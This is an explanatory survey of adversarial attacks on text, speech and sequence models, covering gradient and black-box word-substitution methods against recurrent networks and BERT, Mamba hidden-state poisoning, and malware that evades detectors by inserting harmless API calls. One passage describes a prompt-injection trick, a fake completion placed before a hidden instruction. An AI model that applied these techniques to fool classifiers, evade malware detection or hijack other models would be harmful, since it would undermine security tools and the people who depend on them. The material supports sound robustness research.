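# Adversarial perturbations against text and sequence models

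## What is an adversarial perturbation of a text?

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, chosen to make a machine learning model err. The altered input is an adversarial example. The best-known cases come from computer vision. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted every value in a photograph by 0.007, about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, a strong image classifier of the time, gave the photograph.

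With text, the change may be a misspelling, a synonym or an added word. Someone who wants a classifier to label a negative film review as positive might replace "dull" with "slow" or "du11", and keep trying changes until the label flips. An attacker with access to the model's internals can also leave the words alone and change the numbers that represent them. Both kinds of change depend on how the model turns text into numbers.

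### From text to prediction

A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. Early neural translation systems typically had vocabularies of 30,000 to 50,000 whole words and could not produce any others. Rico Sennrich, Barry Haddow and Alexandra Birch got around this limit in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) by adapting byte pair encoding, a compression algorithm that repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols into a new symbol. Common words become single tokens, while rare words are split into several.

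Most current open models apply the same algorithm to bytes, or fall back to bytes for text that no other token covers, according to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026). Vocabularies have grown from about 50,000 tokens in GPT-2 to 128,000 in Llama 3 and 262,000 in Gemma 3. *Solar Open Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists 200,019 tokens for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

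The effect of an attacker's misspelling depends on how the model turns text into tokens. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks*, built a film-review classifier with a dictionary of 10,000 words and one special entry for everything else. A misspelling outside the dictionary became that special entry, so the classifier could no longer tell which word it was. A byte-level tokenizer keeps the misspelled letters but usually splits them into different tokens, and often more of them.

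The model stores a vector of numbers, called an embedding, for each entry in its vocabulary. Papernot and colleagues used 128 numbers per word. *FreeLB* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2019), a paper on training language models with perturbed embeddings, writes the embedded text as $X = VZ$. Here $V$ is the table of embeddings, and $Z$ represents each token as a "one-hot" vector, which is all zeros except for a single one that marks the token's entry in the table. Every operation after this lookup is smooth. The last is a softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities for the possible labels in a classifier or for every possible next token in a language model.

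A recurrent neural network works through the embeddings in order. It keeps a vector called the state, and at step $t$ it combines the new embedding $x_t$ with the previous state, using the same weights every time:

$$h_t = \tanh(W_{in}\,x_t + W h_{t-1} + b)$$

The influence of an early word has to pass through every later step, and the training signal tends to fade on the way back. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1997), in *Long Short-Term Memory*, addressed this with the LSTM, which adds a memory cell whose content can pass from step to step nearly unchanged. They reported that LSTMs could learn to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps. Gates computed from the current input and the previous state regulate the cell. In the common form described in *Recurrent Neural Networks (RNNs)* (2019), an input gate controls what enters the cell, a forget gate controls how much of the old content stays, and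 an output gate controls what the rest of the network receives. A classifier predicts from the last state or from the average of all the states.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, does without recurrence and processes all positions of an input at once. Since word order would otherwise be lost, it adds to each embedding a vector that encodes its position. Each layer then computes a query, a key and a value vector for every position. The dot products of one position's query with all the keys, scaled and passed through a softmax, give a set of weights, and the output for that position is the weighted sum of the values:

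$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $V$ holds the value vectors, not the embedding table, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. One altered token can therefore affect every other position within a single layer, or every later position in a model that generates text from left to right. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the computation this requires grows with the square of the text's length, because the layer compares all pairs of positions.

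Recurrence has returned because full attention is inefficient on long sequences. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (Afendulev, Dontsov et al., 2026) lists Qwen3.5, Falcon-H1 and Jamba among the open models that combine attention with a recurrent state of fixed size. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent layers for each attention layer. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs* (2026) explains that the recurrent layers handle long sequences efficiently, while full attention preserves exact details that are hard to compress into such a state. So the older work on recurrent networks concerns a mechanism that is in use again, though in a different form.

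### Why text differs from images

An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly, and the small changes add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a single linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and sums the results. If the unit has $n$ inputs and its weights have average magnitude $m$, shifting every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. With 1,000 inputs, an average weight magnitude of 0.1 and a shift of 0.01, the sum changes by 1, a hundred times the change in any one input. They argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same attack to work on them.

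An attacker cannot change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, because a slightly shifted one-hot vector no longer stands for a word, as Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016) observed in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*. The attacker has to pick replacements from a finite list, and the number of combinations rises fast with the number of words replaced. For a review of 71 words and a dictionary of 10,000, there are about 710,000 ways to replace one word and about 250 billion ways to replace two.

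The other difficulty is that a small change to a text can change its meaning. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after every pixel is shifted by 0.007, but one new word can turn a hostile review into a friendly one, and then the model is right to change its output. Zhu and colleagues thought it unclear how to replace words or characters and be sure, without human judges, that the correct label had stayed the same.

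Researchers have therefore worked with two perturbation sets, or definitions of what the attacker may do. The first contains every text that an attacker can reach from the original by, for example, replacing at most five words with words from an approved list. An attack within this set is called a substitution attack. The second set contains vectors, which the attacker produces by adding a perturbation $\delta$ to the embeddings $X$. The only limit is a budget $\epsilon$ on the perturbation's size, usually $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The resulting vectors usually don't match the embedding of any token.

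An attacker who perturbs embeddings can make changes that no text can produce, so Zhu and colleagues called it strictly stronger than one who edits text. But an attacker who edits text may also be able to make changes that the embedding-space attacker can't. Replacing one token with another is equivalent to adding the difference between their embeddings, which is within the budget only if that difference is no longer than $\epsilon$. Inserting a word changes the length of the sequence, which adding a vector to the existing embeddings cannot do.

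An attacker's options also depend on access to the model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can compute gradients, the rates at which the output or the loss changes as each input number changes. A black-box attacker sees only outputs, but can train a substitute model, find adversarial examples against it, and try them on the target, since examples that fool one model often fool another. Papernot and colleagues assumed white-box access in their early attack on a recurrent network and left the substitute method for such networks to later work.

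Embedding-space perturbations ordinarily require white-box access, because a service that accepts text gives its users no way to insert vectors. Miyato and colleagues assumed that an attacker would not have this access. Their assumption is reasonable for a classifier on a company's own servers, but wrong for a model whose weights anyone can download.

### Attacking and training as one problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula. For perturbed embeddings it reads:

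$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,y)}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(X+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, $y$ is the correct label, $L$ is a loss that measures how badly the prediction fits that label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the model fixed and finds the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer adjusts the parameters to minimize the average of this worst-case loss. Adversarial training alternates between the two, computing each perturbation against the current model. For substitution attacks, the formula is the same except that the inner maximum is over the permitted texts.

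For a network of realistic size nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so attackers approximate it. The cheapest approximation takes one step. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to $X$. For a small perturbation the loss is roughly $L + g\cdot\delta$, and the best $\delta$ is the one that makes this dot product largest. Its form depends on how the budget measures size:

$$\delta = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \delta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$$

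The left-hand formula applies when the budget limits the overall length of $\delta$, and Miyato and colleagues used it on word embeddings. The right-hand formula applies when the budget limits each number in $\delta$ separately. It is the "fast gradient sign method" that Goodfellow and colleagues used on images. With a gradient of (4, −3) and a budget of 0.5, the left-hand formula gives (0.4, −0.3) and the right-hand formula gives (0.5, −0.5).

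A straight-line approximation gets worse with distance, so a stronger attack takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD. (The attacker is climbing the loss; the name comes from descending its negative.) In the version that Zhu and colleagues applied to embeddings, each step is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{g(\delta_t)}{\|g(\delta_t)\|}\right)$$

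where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi$ is the projection, which returns any perturbation that has left the budget to the nearest point inside it. For this kind of budget that means shrinking the vector to length $\epsilon$ without changing its direction.

In a small example, the perturbation has only two numbers, the budget is 0.5 and the step size is 0.6. If the attack has reached (0.45, 0) and the gradient there points along (0, 1), the next step leads to (0.45, 0.6). This vector has length $\sqrt{0.2025 + 0.36} = 0.75$, which exceeds the budget, so the projection multiplies both numbers by 0.5/0.75 and gives (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. The first number drops from 0.45 to 0.3 because the second number now uses part of the budget. The following step starts from (0.3, 0.4) with a newly computed gradient. In the film-review classifier, the same calculation would run over 71 × 128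 numbers, or about 9,000, for an average review.

A PGD attack of $K$ steps needs $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes through the network for every batch of training data, while ordinary training needs one of each.

If the true inner maximum is low for an input, no allowed perturbation does much harm there, which makes the formula attractive as a definition of security. A search that finds no harmful perturbation is weaker evidence, because it may have missed one. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the losses it reached were tightly clustered. They conjectured that no other gradient-based method would do much better. Their evidence came from two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR10, and from perturbations that could vary continuously, so it does not carry over to a search through discrete words.

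### Attack, accuracy and defence

People use this mathematics to attack models, to raise their accuracy and to defend them. Goodfellow and colleagues did all three in 2014 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Their one-step perturbation made a network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. Training on perturbed digits lowered the error on ordinary ones from 0.94% to 0.84%, a difference of about ten images in a test set of 10,000. It also cut the error on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Networks trained on digits with random noise of the same maximum size still got 86% to 90% of the adversarial examples wrong.

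Success at one of these purposes is poor evidence of success at another. Zhu and colleagues cited results in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by as much as 10% on CIFAR10 and 15% on the much larger ImageNet, whereas earlier work on language models had found that it raised accuracy. Miyato and colleagues, who first applied the method to word embeddings, proposed it only as a way to train better classifiers and said they did not intend it as a defence.

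Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right. Accuracy under attack is the share of all inputs that it still gets right after an attacker has tried to alter each one, so inputs it got wrong from the start count as errors. Attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that reach their goal. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 reviews correctly, and an attacker attacks those 900 and changes the classifier's label on 720. Clean accuracy is 90%, accuracy under attack is 18% (180 of 1,000), and attack success rate is 80% (720 of 900). When a language model answers questions, there may be no correct label to change, and the attacker's goal is then some unwanted output, such as instructions that the model should have refused to give.

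Clean accuracy depends only on the model and the test set, while the other two figures also depend on the perturbation set, the budget, the attacker's access and how hard the attacker searched. The CIFAR10 network of Mądry and colleagues had 46% accuracy against their strongest white-box attack and 64% against attacks transferred from other models. Even 46% is only an upper bound on the network's accuracy against the worst perturbations within the budget, because a better search might make it misclassify more inputs.

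## How are adversarial sequences crafted against recurrent networks?

A gradient-based attack requires calculating how the output changes when each input changes. In a network without loops, the chain rule does this by multiplying the derivatives of all the operations between the input and the output. In a recurrent network, each state feeds into the computation of the next, and this loop means the chain rule doesn't apply directly. In 2016, Papernot and colleagues dealt with this by unfolding the loop, a technique already used to train recurrent networks. They then used the derivatives to choose replacement words for film reviews.

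### Unfolding the recurrence

Unfolding means writing out one copy of the network for each time step, with each copy passing its state to the next. With three inputs, a starting state of zero and no biases, the last state is

$$h_3 = \tanh\big(W_{in}x_3 + W\tanh(W_{in}x_2 + W\tanh(W_{in}x_1))\big)$$

This expression contains no loop, so the chain rule works on it. The derivatives form a table called the Jacobian:

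$$J[i,j] = \frac{\partial y^{(j)}}{\partial x^{(i)}}$$

Each entry is the rate at which output step $j$ changes as input step $i$ changes. For a classifier, $j$ stands for a label instead of a step.

A network with one number per step is small enough to work through by hand. Let $h_t = \tanh(0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t)$, with $h_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 0.2$ and $x_2 = 0.1$. The states are $h_1 = \tanh(0.2) \approx 0.197$ and $h_2 = \tanh(0.5 \times 0.197 + 0.1) \approx 0.196$. The slope of tanh at any point is one minus the square of its value there, so

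$$\frac{\partial h_2}{\partial x_2} = 1 - h_2^2 \approx 0.96 \qquad\qquad \frac{\partial h_2}{\partial x_1} = (1 - h_2^2)\times 0.5 \times (1 - h_1^2) \approx 0.46$$

The final state is about twice as sensitive to the second input as to the first. Raising the second input by 0.1 increases the final state by 0.094, and raising the first by 0.1 increases it by 0.045. The derivatives predict increases of 0.096 and 0.046.

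Each further step back multiplies the sensitivity by 0.5 and by another slope, which is never more than 1. Ten steps before the end, the sensitivity is below 0.001, so an attacker gains almost nothing by changing that input. An LSTM's memory cell slows this fading. The film-review classifier that Papernot and colleagues attacked also averaged the LSTM's output over all positions, which gave early words a short path to the predicted label.

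### From a direction to a word

For that classifier, the Jacobian entry for one word and one label is a vector of 128 numbers, one for each number in the word's embedding. This vector gives the direction in which the label's score rises fastest. To lower the score, the attacker wants to move each number in the embedding the opposite way, but the result has to be the embedding of a word in the dictionary.

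The algorithm of Papernot and colleagues starts from the label $y$ that the classifier gives the review. It picks a position $i$ and searches the dictionary $D$ for the word

$$w = \arg\min_{z \in D}\; \big\|\,\mathrm{sgn}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sgn}(J[i,y])\,\big\|$$

Here $x_i$ is the embedding of the current word and $\mathrm{sgn}$ keeps only the sign of each number. The algorithm replaces the current word with $w$ and runs the classifier again. If the label has not changed, it goes on to another word.

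Suppose each embedding had only two numbers, the current word's embedding were (0.5, −0.2), and the Jacobian entry were (0.8, −0.3). Lowering the score would require decreasing the first number and increasing the second. A candidate at (0.1, 0.4) does both, while one at (0.1, −0.6) decreases both numbers and so matches only one of the two signs. The first candidate is therefore chosen.

The rule uses only signs, so it doesn't account for how far a candidate moves. A word at (0.4, −0.1) ties with the one at (0.1, 0.4), although the gradient predicts that the score will drop by 0.11 for the nearer word and 0.50 for the farther one. Later attacks on transformers rank swaps by this predicted change. Papernot and colleagues did not say how to choose the position $i$, and their pseudocode keeps using the Jacobian of the original review after several words have changed.

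### The film-review test

Papernot and colleagues trained their LSTM on a little over 2,000 reviews, all of which it labelled correctly. They then attacked 2,000 of those reviews, and the LSTM misclassified every one. The attack changed an average of 9.18 words per review, and the average review was 71.06 words long.

The algorithm can replace any number of words and stops only when the label flips, so its 100% success rate is less informative than the average of 9.18 replacements, about one word in eight.

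The attack result also comes from reviews the network was trained on. The classifier's accuracy on 500 unmodified test reviews was only 78.21%, so it fit its training reviews much better than it generalized to new ones. Papernot and colleagues did not report accuracy under attack on the test reviews.

Papernot and colleagues print one example, which changes "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." into "Excellent wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night." The change makes the sentence ungrammatical and adds a strongly positive word. A human reader would probably still take it as a complaint, but nine such changes could leave a review with no clear opinion. The algorithm does nothing to prevent this, since it compares candidate words only by the signs of their embeddings. Papernot and colleagues left grammar and meaning to future work.

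### Changing chosen steps of an output sequence

Some recurrent networks output a whole sequence, such as a forecast for each of the next ten days, so there is no label for an attacker to change. In Papernot and colleagues' formulation, the attacker instead picks a desired output sequence $y^*$ and looks for the smallest input change that brings the network's output within a distance $\Delta$ of it.

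To change output step $j$ alone, the attacker looks for inputs with large Jacobian entries for step $j$ and small entries for all other steps. The attacker then shifts those inputs in the direction $\mathrm{sgn}(J[i,j]) \times \mathrm{sgn}(y^*_j)$, where $y^*_j$ is the desired value. Taken literally, this rule can move the output away from the desired value. For example, if the output is 3 and the desired value is 1, the attack raises the output because the desired value is positive. Replacing $\mathrm{sgn}(y^*_j)$ with the sign of the desired value minus the current value would fix this.

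Papernot and colleagues tried the method on a small network they had trained on 100 pairs of random sequences. Each sequence had ten steps, with five numbers per input step and three per output step. They made each output step depend strongly on the input one or two steps earlier. In the example they plotted, they changed one number at output step 5 and another at output step 8 by making large changes to single numbers at input steps 4 and 6. These delays of one and two steps match the ones built into the data, so they had found the right inputs using the Jacobian.

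The only evidence for this version of the attack is that one plot. The paper reports no success rate and no measure of how far the other outputs moved. The inputs were also continuous, so the test did not require finding real words.

### Translation

A translation model outputs a sequence of words, and the number of possible sentences is practically unlimited. Cheng, Yi and colleagues (2018), in *Seq2Sick*, asked for less than a complete target sentence. In one version of their attack, a chosen keyword has to appear somewhere in the output. If $z_t^{(y)}$ is the score of word $y$ at output position $t$, and $k$ is the keyword, the attacker minimizes

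$$L = \min_t \Big( \max_{y \neq k} z_t^{(y)} - z_t^{(k)} \Big)$$

The expression in brackets is the highest score of any other word at position $t$ minus the keyword's score. Taking the minimum over positions lets the attack work at whichever position has the smallest difference. When the difference is negative, the keyword has the highest score at that position.

To find the input, Cheng and colleagues used projected gradient descent with a different projection. After each gradient step, they moved every vector to the nearest embedding in the vocabulary, so the result was always a sequence of real words. They also penalized the sum of the lengths of the individual word changes, which drives most of the changes to exactly zero and leaves only a few words different. Projecting after every step was important, because all 100 attempts to force keywords into a summary failed when they optimized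 the vectors freely and looked up the nearest words only at the end.

The attack forced one keyword into the output of an English-to-German LSTM translation model with attention for all 500 sentences tested. These sentences averaged 11.5 words, and the attack changed 1.8 of them on average. Forcing two keywords worked in 91.0% of cases, with an average of 4.0 words changed. Forcing three worked in 69.6%, with an average of 5.3 words changed, nearly half of an average sentence.

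The altered sentences are often nonsense. To get "Hund sitzt" ("dog sits") into a translation, the attack changed "Two men wearing swim trunks jump" to "Two men wearing dog Leon comes". Cheng and colleagues argued that their attack preserved meaning because an automatic sentiment classifier gave a different result for only 2.2% of altered sentences in a summarization test. This is weak evidence, since a sentence can lose its meaning and keep its sentiment. Their claim that the sentences stayed grammatical is also hard to accept. When the attack forced two keywords into the summaries of one set of news sentences, the perplexity of the sentences, which is higher for less predictable text, rose from 102 to 352.

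They also attacked a transformer and reported a success rate 17% lower for one keyword, which they took as a sign that transformers are more robust. But the transformer split words into pieces while the LSTM used whole words, so attention may not explain the whole difference.

### Speech recognition

A sound recording is a long list of numbers rather than a series of words from a fixed vocabulary, so an attacker can change each number slightly, as with the pixels of an image. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, which converts a recording into 50 short frames per second and passes them through an LSTM. For each frame, the network outputs a probability for every character and for a blank.

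A decoder merges repeated characters and drops the blanks, so many frame-by-frame strings produce the same phrase. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of those strings' total probability. Carlini and Wagner held the network fixed, computed this loss for the phrase they wanted, and followed its gradient back through the LSTM and the preprocessing to every sample in the recording. They limited the perturbation's loudness and lowered the limit each time they found a solution.

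Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings, with ten wrong target phrases for each, and it produced the exact target every time. The perturbation averaged 31 decibels quieter than the recording, so its peak was about 3% of the recording's peak. They compared this to the difference between a person talking and the background noise of a quiet room. They could also get music transcribed as speech, with a somewhat louder perturbation.

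A single gradient step could cause transcription errors but could not produce a chosen phrase, because the loss fell at first and then levelled off well before the transcription matched the target. Carlini and Wagner attributed this to the preprocessing and the LSTM's many iterations, which make the output far from linear in the input. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear argument for images therefore applies only partly to speech.

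The attack required white-box access and about an hour of computing per recording on one graphics card. It failed when Carlini and Wagner played the recording through a speaker and re-recorded it with a microphone. Slight random noise also defeated the basic version, although they could make the perturbation survive such noise by allowing it to be about 10 decibels louder.

### Malware

Some security products classify a program by its sequence of API calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things such as open or write a file. Deleting or replacing a call may break the malware, but an attacker can safely add one that does nothing. Rosenberg, Shabtai and colleagues (2017), in *Generic Black-Box End-to-End Attack …*, adapted Papernot and colleagues' word-replacement rule to insert calls instead.

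The attack does not need access to the target's parameters. It trains a substitute recurrent network on labels that the target returns, starting from 70 programs and using the substitute's Jacobian to generate new inputs until it has 2,240. It then picks a random position and inserts the call that shifts the sequence closest to the desired direction. Each insertion pushes every later call back one place, so the comparison covers the whole window of 140 calls. The attack repeats this until the target labels the window as harmless.

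After the attack, an LSTM with 98.26% clean accuracy missed 99.99% of the malware it had previously detected. Attacks using the same recurrent substitute succeeded about 70% of the time against logistic regression and support vector machines. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the greater difference between these simpler models and the substitute. They built all the targets themselves because no commercial detector of this kind was open to testing.

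The inserted calls did harmless things, such as reading zero bytes from a valid file. Rosenberg and colleagues ran all 18,000 altered programs and found that each still made its original calls in the original order, with the same return values. The text attacks couldn't offer nearly this good evidence that their changes preserved meaning, because an altered film review can't be run to check that it still means the same thing.

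They also tried both methods on film reviews. Both had a 100% success rate, but theirs added an average of 11.25 words per review, while the older method needed 51.25. The latter figure is more than five times what Papernot and colleagues had reported, which suggests that the number of changes depends heavily on the classifier and the reviews.

An attacker can also train a recurrent network to generate irrelevant calls and insert them into the original sequence, as described in *Black-Box Attacks against RNN based Malware Detection Algorithms* (2017). *Defense Methods Against Adversarial Examples for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) reports methods that cut the number of examples that evade detection by more than 85%.

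### State-space models

Many of the recurrent layers in recent language models are state-space models. Their basic update is

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

The recurrence in a state-space model has no tanh, so it is simple to unfold. In S4, an early model of this family, the matrices are fixed, and the sensitivity of output $t$ to an earlier input $i$ within a layer is $C A^{t-i} B$ regardless of the text. Mamba, a later model, computes the matrices from the current token, so a token can affect how much of the earlier text stays in the state.

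Researchers have found an attack that harms Mamba but not some transformers, though the published tests do not show which design is more robust in general. *A Survey of RWKV* (2024) reports that the behaviour of RWKV, another family of recurrent language models, under attack is not yet well understood.

*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on images fed in pixel by pixel. A standard set of four strong attacks brought every ordinarily trained model below 1% accuracy on both MNIST and CIFAR10. Adversarial training with PGD raised accuracy on CIFAR10 under the same attacks to between 26% and 33%.

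Qi and colleagues concluded that attention helps state-space models benefit from adversarial training, but their results are less clear. Mega, the only one of the five models they tested that uses attention, had the highest clean accuracy after adversarial training. Under the strongest attacks, its accuracy was the best of the five (37.5%) with one training method and the worst (25.8%) with another. None of the five was a pure transformer. *Understanding Robustness of Visual State Space Models for Image Classification* (2024) compares state-space models with transformers on unusual and corrupted photographs. The smallest state-space model did clearly better than transformers of its size, and the larger ones did about as well or slightly worse. However, those images were not perturbed to fool the specific models being tested, so the results are weak evidence about gradient-based attacks.

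The Jacobian, the table of derivatives that Papernot and colleagues used to choose words, can also help to train a model that is harder to attack. In *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, Bouri and Saoud (2025) trained LSTM, S4 and convolutional text classifiers with a penalty on the largest values that the Jacobian's entries could take, a bound that is also useful in proofs. They reported up to 8.8% better robustness than existing defences.

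*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) presents the attack on Mamba. Mamba multiplies its state by $A_t$ at each token, and a small $A_t$ shrinks the contribution of earlier tokens. A short phrase whose tokens all produce a small $A_t$ can therefore erase most of what the state held, and its last token can then fill the state with something else. A transformer can still attend to the earlier tokens.

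Le Mercier and colleagues gave each model a scientific abstract, then one of seven such phrases, then six unrelated abstracts, and finally true-or-false questions about the first abstract. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba-2.8b scored 0.24 without a phrase and averaged 0.09 with one. Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size trained on the same data, did not get worse on average, but its score without a phrase was only 0.03, which left little room to fall. SmolLM3-3B, a stronger transformer, scored 1.00 without a phrase and at least 0.98 with each one. Unlike Mamba, it had been trained to follow instructions, and the task was easy for it, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of architecture.

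Attention seems to help in hybrid models. Jamba-1.7-Mini, in which seven of every eight layers are Mamba layers, scored at least 0.99 with all seven phrases. An optimized sequence of tokens lowered its score to chance, but that sequence contained a special end-of-document marker and had the same effect on Pythia.

Le Mercier and colleagues found better evidence of Jamba's vulnerability in prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in text the model is meant to process. Adding several of their tricks before the hidden instruction raised the attack's success score from 0.49 to 0.74 on Jamba and from 0.40 to 0.51 on an 8-billion-parameter Llama transformer, but lowered it from 0.27 to 0.17 on a 70-billion-parameter Llama.

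One trick is a fake completion, a passage that makes the original task look finished. In tests on Mamba, it accounted for most of the damage, even when its wording had nothing to do with forgetting. Used alone in prompt injection, it multiplied the success score by 1.46 on both Jamba and the larger Llama model. Since Llama is a transformer, the equal increase suggests that the weakness is not specific to recurrent layers.

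## How are word and character changes chosen against transformers?

An attacker who edits a text has to choose which position to change and what to put there. There are too many possible replacements to test them all, so the attacker needs a quick way to find the few worth testing.

BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018, is the usual target in this research. It learned language by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides. Developers then fine-tune it, or train it further, on labelled examples of one task, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones.

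### Scoring every replacement with one gradient

A white-box attacker can estimate the effect of every possible replacement at once. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, did this for single characters, using the gradient of the loss with respect to the one-hot vectors. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, wrote the same estimate in terms of embeddings:

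$$\text{score} = (e' - e)\cdot g$$

Here $e$ is the embedding of the current token, $e'$ is the embedding of a candidate, and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to $e$. The score is the predicted change in the loss, so an attacker who wants the model to miss the correct label picks the candidate with the highest score.

Suppose the gradient is (0.8, −0.3) and the current word is at (0.1, 0.4). A candidate at (0.5, 0.2) differs from it by (0.4, −0.2), which gives a score of 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38. A candidate at (0.3, 0.9) differs by (0.2, 0.5) and scores 0.16 − 0.15 = 0.01. The second candidate is farther away, but most of that distance is in a direction that lowers the loss.

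The score assumes that the gradient is constant between the old embedding and the new one. This is nearly true for a tiny step, but another token's embedding may be far away. Suppose the first component of the gradient falls steadily from 0.8 at the current word to −0.8 at the first candidate. Its average over the jump is then zero, and the loss rises by 0.06 instead of the estimated 0.38. The estimates also go out of date when the attacker changes several tokens, because each change alters the gradient at the other positions.

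Wallace and colleagues therefore used the score only to make a shortlist. They ran the model on the top-scoring candidates for each position and kept those with the best actual loss, which greatly improved their results. They also tried moving the embedding a small step along the gradient and looking up the nearest token, but that search converged more slowly.

To choose multiple changes, Ebrahimi and colleagues used a beam search, which keeps the ten most promising altered texts at each stage and computes a new gradient for each. Making ten changes takes on the order of 100 forward and 100 backward passes. Measuring every possible change exactly would multiply the number of forward passes by the length of the text and the size of the alphabet.

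The attack targeted a character-level classifier that combined a convolutional network with an LSTM. The classifier sorted items from AG News, a standard dataset, into four topics with 91.7% accuracy on unaltered text. The attack succeeded on 98.2% of items, reducing accuracy to about 2%. In a separate test that also allowed insertions and deletions, the attack changed an average of 4.2% of the characters.

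The word-level version was much less successful. Ebrahimi and colleagues required each new word to have a similar embedding and the same part of speech as the old one, and did not allow changes to very common words such as "the". Against a convolutional sentiment classifier, they found only 41 adversarial examples with one or two changed words, about 2% of the reviews that the classifier had labelled correctly. Few of the words that the gradient ranked highly were acceptable replacements.

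Neither version was tested on a transformer, and the character version does not apply directly to BERT, which reads pieces of words and so has no gradient for a single letter. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) describes an attack that splits a vulnerable word into pieces and uses gradients to search for replacement pieces. Penalties keep the new word close to the old one in appearance and length.

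### Finding the important words without a gradient

A black-box attacker has no access to gradients but can often see the model's confidence in each label. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) presented in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, uses this confidence to choose which words to change. It deletes each word in turn and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls.

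Suppose a classifier is 95% confident that "The restaurant service was poor" is negative. If its confidence falls to 94% without "restaurant" and to 60% without "poor", their importance scores are 0.01 and 0.35, and the attack starts with "poor". If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler adds the rise in confidence in the new label to the score.

This ranking makes a large difference. When Jin and colleagues repeated the attack with randomly chosen positions but the same share of changed words, BERT's accuracy on AG News was 80.8% instead of 12.5%. On SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither, accuracy was 59.2% instead of 4.0%.

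To rank words by importance, *BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) replaces each one with a mask token instead of deleting it. On MNLI, a varied dataset of sentence pairs, BERT's accuracy fell to 7.9% when the attack changed the most important words first, 20.2% when it changed random words and 27.2% when it changed the least important words first. The ranking mattered less than it did for TextFooler, although the tasks and the limits on changes were different.

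### Finding a replacement that fits

Once TextFooler has chosen a word, it looks for up to 50 near neighbours in an existing set of embeddings adjusted so that synonyms lie close together. It keeps those with the same part of speech as the original, then tries each one in the sentence and discards it if a separate model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, rates the new sentence as too different from the old.

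If any remaining candidate changes the label, the attack uses the one that keeps the sentence most similar to the original, then stops. Otherwise, it uses the candidate that lowers the model's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In one film review, it changed "contrived situations" to "engineered circumstances" and "totally" to "fully", which changed an LSTM's label from negative to positive.

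The synonym list does not depend on the sentence. *BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) gives the example of "poor" in the restaurant sentence, where a list might suggest "broke". A model trained to fill in hidden words would suggest words that suit restaurant service, such as "terrible". Both BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT in this way to propose replacements, and their target is a separately fine-tuned BERT.

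BAE masks the chosen word and takes BERT's 50 most likely fillers. If "good" is masked in "the food was good", "bad" fits as well as any synonym, so BAE filters out such suggestions with the sentence encoder and a list of antonyms. BERT-Attack leaves the original word visible so that it influences BERT's suggestions. One run of BERT then gives candidates for every position, but the attack still has to filter out antonyms in sentiment tasks. When a word consists of several tokens, BERT-Attack combines the suggestions for each token and ranks the combinations by plausibility.

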